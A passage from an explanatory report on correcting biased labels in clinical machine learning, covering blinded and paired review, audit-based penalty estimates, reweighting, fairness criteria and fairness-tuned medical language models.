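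The change of outcome could explain part of that drop, since an ECG that suggests a treatable blockage doesn't necessarily predict death. A second comparison avoids this difficulty by testing all the models on the same outcome in the same untested American patients. The researchers trained these models on different heart diagnoses at a hospital in Chongqing, China. A model trained to detect a fully or nearly blocked artery, which often shows on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.71. One trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.31. Of the tenth of patients the unstable angina model rated most at risk, 5.7% had a cardiac event, compared with 34.3% of the tenth it rated safest.

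A common correction is to give more weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones. In the researchers' simulation, this failed when the weights used only the model's inputs, but worked when they also used the information that had led doctors to order the test. In a hospital, much of that information is in the notes, which is a reason to keep their medical content when removing stigmatizing language. The most reliable solution is to test a random sample of the patients whom clinicians would not have tested. That is practical for a questionnaire or a blood test, but hard to justify for an invasive procedure.

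Treatment decisions can also make an outcome unknowable. When doctors withdraw life support from a patient in a coma and the patient dies, no one can tell whether the patient would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, a decision to limit treatment or another medical crisis made it impossible to know whether they would have recovered. If a developer labels all 1,429 as unable to recover, the model mostly learns to predict when physicians limit treatment.

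Shen and colleagues instead used three to five experts' estimates of each patient's chance of recovery with continued treatment. Training their model to match these estimates generally made it less accurate for the patients whose outcomes were known. Nobody can check the estimates, so experts who shared the treating physicians' pessimism would pass it on to the model.

### Blinded and paired review

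When no usable outcome exists, a developer still depends on reviewers but can control what they see. The experts who judged the cardiac arrest cases read summaries without identifying details. For a decision about pain, a blinded reviewer might see the patient's age, weight, vital signs, test results, past doses and own pain score, but not the patient's name, race or descriptions by earlier clinicians.

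Removing racial terms from a note would hide the patient's race from most reviewers, but it would leave phrases such as "narcotic dependent", so the reviewer should not see the narrative either. However, the narrative may be the only place that mentions a medically important fact, such as a bad reaction to the last dose. Someone therefore has to read the original note to extract such facts, and that person will see the wording withheld from the reviewer.

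Reviewers can also judge two versions of a case that differ in one feature. Kusner and Loftus describe this method in *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), an essay in the course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A researcher writes two patient profiles that are identical except for the name, with each name associated with a different ethnic group. If the treatment recommendations are the same, the name is not a source of bias.

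If each reviewer sees only one version of the pair, as in the vignette experiments, the difference between the two groups' answers measures their bias. A reviewer who sees both versions side by side will probably spot the changed phrase and answer consistently. This hides the bias but may produce a better label, because the reviewer has had to decide whether the phrase should matter. The developer can then use that one answer as the target for both versions. Some pairs should contain two identical versions, so the developer can measure how often reviewers contradict themselves by chance.

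Pairs can enter the training directly as well. If f(x₁) and f(x₂) are the model's answers to two versions of a note, the developer can train it to minimize

error on the label + γ · (f(x₁) − f(x₂))²

where a larger γ puts more pressure on the model to answer both alike. This reduces sensitivity to wording but not learned undertreatment, because the second term is zero whenever the two answers match. Kusner and Loftus warn of another limit, which is that few aspects of a person are as easy to change as a name, so paired tests can underestimate discrimination.

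Paired tests are already common for auditing finished models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) uses them to audit six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini.

Patients could join the reviewers. Kusner and Loftus recommend developing algorithms with the people the algorithms are likely to affect, and propose a rotating panel to examine the effects of algorithmic decisions. In the ratings of Med-PaLM 2, members of the public reported more bias than physicians did. A patient with sickle cell disease can say whether an answer treats her as a liar, or whether it ignores the usual reasons for missing a dose, but may not know whether 4 mg of hydromorphone is safe. The developer would get more from patients by asking them the first two questions and leaving doses to clinicians and outcome data. Recruiting and paying patients costs money, and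 the developer must either get permission to show them real records or use invented cases. The patients who volunteer may also differ from those who have stopped going to the doctor.

### Estimating a penalty from 100 audited cases

Blinded review and patients' own scores are too expensive to collect for millions of old records, but a sample may be enough to estimate the bias in the rest. Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on many thousands of nurses' estimates of patients' pain, from 0 to 10. For 100 new patients, 50 from group A and 50 others, the hospital also asks each patient to enter a score before the nurse arrives, and uses that score as the independent reference.

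- In group A, the nurses' estimates average 2.1 points below the patients' scores.
- Among the other patients, they average 0.3 points below.

The estimated penalty for group A is 2.1 − 0.3 = 1.8 points. If the gap between nurse and patient has a standard deviation of 2 points within each group, the standard error of the estimate is

√(2²/50 + 2²/50) = 0.4

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.4, or about 0.8. The penalty is therefore probably between 1.0 and 2.6 points. The developer adds 1.8 to the nurses' estimates for group A before training the model.

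The correction is imprecise but still worth making. Without it, a true penalty of 1.8 would add 1.8², or 3.24, to the expected squared error for each patient in group A. After the correction, the uncertainty in the estimate adds only about 0.4², or 0.16. Auditing 400 patients instead of 100 would halve the margin of error.

The audit should include equal numbers from each group. If group A made up a tenth of patients and the hospital chose 100 at random, it would get about ten from group A, and the margin of error would grow to 1.3 points. Auditing yes-or-no decisions requires larger samples. Suppose 50 patients in each group needed a drug, and clinicians gave it to 80% of them in one group and 50% in the other. The gap of 30 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 18.

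The audit works because the hospital has assumed that its reference, the patient's score, is right, and no amount of data on the nurses' behavior could replace that assumption. If the reference is also biased, the audit measures only the difference between the two biases. For example, if physicians had supplied the reference instead, and had read the same notes and taken off one point, a true penalty of two points would look like a penalty of one.

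An average can also hide variation within a group. If nurses score half of group A 3.6 points too low and the other half correctly, adding 1.8 points to every score in the group leaves the first half 1.8 points too low and makes the second half 1.8 points too high. If a phrase such as "narcotic dependent" causes the lower scores, the hospital should compare patients with and without the phrase in their notes. It should also repeat the audit periodically, since clinicians' habits change.

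### Reweighting the training examples

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, note that a court could see editing the recorded labels as training on falsified data. Their method leaves every label as it is and changes how much each example counts in training.

They assume that unbiased labels exist but nobody has seen them, and that these labels satisfy some fairness condition, such as equal treatment rates in two groups. They also assume that the person who wrote the recorded labels was trying to be accurate, and so stayed as close to the unbiased labels as the bias allowed. They measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It follows that

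true probability ∝ recorded probability × exp(λ·c)

where c expresses the fairness condition and λ is a number that depends on the size of the bias. Giving each example the right weight is therefore equivalent to training on the unbiased labels, though with a somewhat different mix of patients.

For a treatment that clinicians give too rarely to group A, the weights within that group are

- treated patients: e^λ / (1 + e^λ)
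- untreated patients: 1 / (1 + e^λ)

and every patient outside the group has a weight of ½. Suppose the right treatment rate is 80% for everyone, but clinicians treat only 50% of group A. The method then needs e^λ = 4, so treated patients in group A get a weight of 0.8 and untreated ones 0.2. Of 100 patients in the group, the 50 treated ones have a total weight of 40 and the 50 untreated ones a total of 10. The weighted treatment rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%. A model trained with these weights has no gap between the groups to learn, even if the notes reveal who belongs to which.

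The developer does not know λ, so the algorithm starts with equal weights, trains a model, measures the gap in its predictions, adjusts λ and trains again until the gap closes. It needs each patient's group only during training. Repeated training takes little computation for a small classifier but a great deal for a large language model.

Jiang and Nachum had true labels in one of their tests, which used images of handwritten digits. They changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2". A model trained on the altered labels was right 88.2% of the time. Reweighting raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% achieved by a model trained on the true labels. Their other datasets covered banking, crime, credit and income. In the reoffending data, reweighting cut a measure of the gap in prediction rates from 0.20 to 0.02, while the error rate rose from 31.5% to 35.4%. Since the recorded labels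 may be biased, a higher error rate against them does not prove that the predictions got worse.

The researchers knew that about 10% of the digit images should be labelled "2" and gave the method that figure, but hospitals seldom know the right treatment rate. Equal rates across groups would be wrong for the knee patients, because the Black patients were in more pain. Requiring equal rates also leaves the rate itself undecided, since a developer could make the groups match at 80%, 50% or anywhere between. An audit with an independent reference can supply the right rate, and the developer can then choose λ to match it.

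### Choosing between fairness criteria

Several definitions of fairness could serve as the condition, and some would make a good model worse when the labels are biased. *Demographic parity* requires equal recommendation rates in each group. *Equal opportunity* requires the model to identify the same share of the patients who should get treatment in each group. *Equalized odds* also requires it to wrongly recommend treatment at the same rate in each group.

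Suppose groups A and B each have 100 patients, 50 of whom need a drug. Clinicians gave it to all 50 in group B but to only 40 of the 50 in group A. A perfect model recommends it for all 50 in each group. Judged against the clinicians' records, the model passes the test of equal opportunity because it recommends the drug for everyone who received it. But it also recommends the drug for the ten patients in group A who needed it and did not get it. These recommendations count as overtreatment of ten of the 60 patients in group A who did not receive the drug, compared with none of the 50 in group B, so the model fails equalized odds.

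*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves a general version of this result. When the labels wrongly mark some members of one group as negative, equal opportunity and a form of reweighting can each recover the best classifier under certain conditions. Equalized odds and demographic parity are not enough. Demographic parity would work in the example above only because the two groups have the same need.

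Fairness criteria can conflict even when the labels are perfect. A risk flag is *calibrated* if it indicates the same chance of illness in every group. Suppose 80% of flagged patients and 10% of unflagged patients are ill in every group. If the model flags 50 of 100 patients in one group, it finds 40 of the 45 who are ill, or 89%. If it flags 20 of 100 in another group, where illness is less common, it finds 16 of the 24 who are ill, or 67%. The flag is calibrated, but the model is three times as likely to miss an ill patient in the second group. Loftus and others explain, in a paper that Stoyanovich and Wood also excerpt, that calibration and equalized odds cannot both hold except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

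A developer could equalize the two rates by making the model miss ill patients in the first group more often, but that would help nobody. For pain relief, it is usually better to ask which patients a wrong answer would harm and how badly, and then check the model's errors against the best available reference in each group.

### Written principles and AI feedback

Human reviewers have to be paid for every answer they read, so developers also use AI models to compare answers. Developers may write principles for the AI reviewer to apply, for example that two notes with the same medical facts should lead to the same dose. They then train a reward model on the AI reviewer's choices, as they would on human ratings.

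Patients and clinicians can read a written principle and object to it, which they cannot do with an attitude that raters share without mentioning it. But the principle about equal doses does not specify the dose. The AI reviewer has to determine the dose from its own training, which includes public writing about medicine and the preferences of whoever rated its answers. The result therefore combines the views of the people who wrote the principles with those of many others whom nobody chose for this purpose.

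Researchers have tried a version of this in medicine. In *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness* (2024), they treat a "teacher" model's answers to medical questions as the gold standard and train a second model to prefer answers like those. *FairLLaVA* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a teacher ranks answers to prompts that differ only in the patient's demographics. It also warns that a related method, which ranks several answers for every training example, requires a lot of computing.

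A teacher can pass on its own response to stigmatizing language, so any of the nine models in *Artificial Intolerance* would be a poor judge of answers based on stigmatizing notes. A developer could reduce the problem by showing the teacher only a neutral version of the note and training the student to give the teacher's answer when shown the stigmatizing version. Suppose the right amount is 8, and the teacher recommends 6 after the neutral note and 4 after the stigmatizing one. The student would learn to recommend 6 for both, which is better than 4 but keeps the teacher's error of 2 on the neutral note.

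Another approach is to constrain the reward model. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) adds fairness conditions to the reward model's training so that it does not simply reproduce prejudice in human preferences, and proves that the fairness carries over to the language model trained with that reward model. The method is not specific to medicine, and the developer still has to choose the fairness condition. The paper recommends using it alongside other safeguards, such as filtering the data.

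Such methods often need expensive labels showing which group each example concerns, according to *C2PO* (2025). Labels for stigmatizing language may cost less than labels for race, because a detector can find many of the notes that contain such language.

### Tests on clinical language models

The strongest evidence for changing the target comes from models that weren't trained on clinicians' notes. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with insurance claims, the knee study with X-rays, and Schubert and colleagues with ECGs. Jiang and Nachum used no medical data. Researchers have tried some related methods on medical language models, mainly to reduce differences between demographic groups.

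*mFARM* (2025) tested four open-source models, two of them medical, on cases with the same clinical facts but different patient demographics. It found that light fine-tuning raised accuracy while maintaining fairness. A model scores well only if it is both fair and clinically accurate. The accuracy requirement matters because a useless model that gave every patient the same answer would pass any test that only compares answers across paired cases.

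*EQPO* (2025) reweights examples during reinforcement learning to make performance more equal across demographic groups. The researchers applied it to models that read medical images as well as text, using seven clinical datasets, and released two of the resulting models. The method may help where a model performs badly for a group because the data contain few examples of it, but it would not remove a penalty from the labels. If clinicians recorded doses two points too low for group A, a model that matched the recorded doses equally well for every group would still learn the full penalty.

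Changing the worked examples in a model's prompt is cheaper than retraining it. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection*, chose examples that were relevant to the case and balanced across demographic groups. This consistently reduced differences by gender, race and ethnicity on several sets of medical images, with little loss of accuracy. But each example includes an answer for the model to imitate. If those answers come from clinicians who undertreated group A, a balanced selection will contain more of those clinicians' mistakes.
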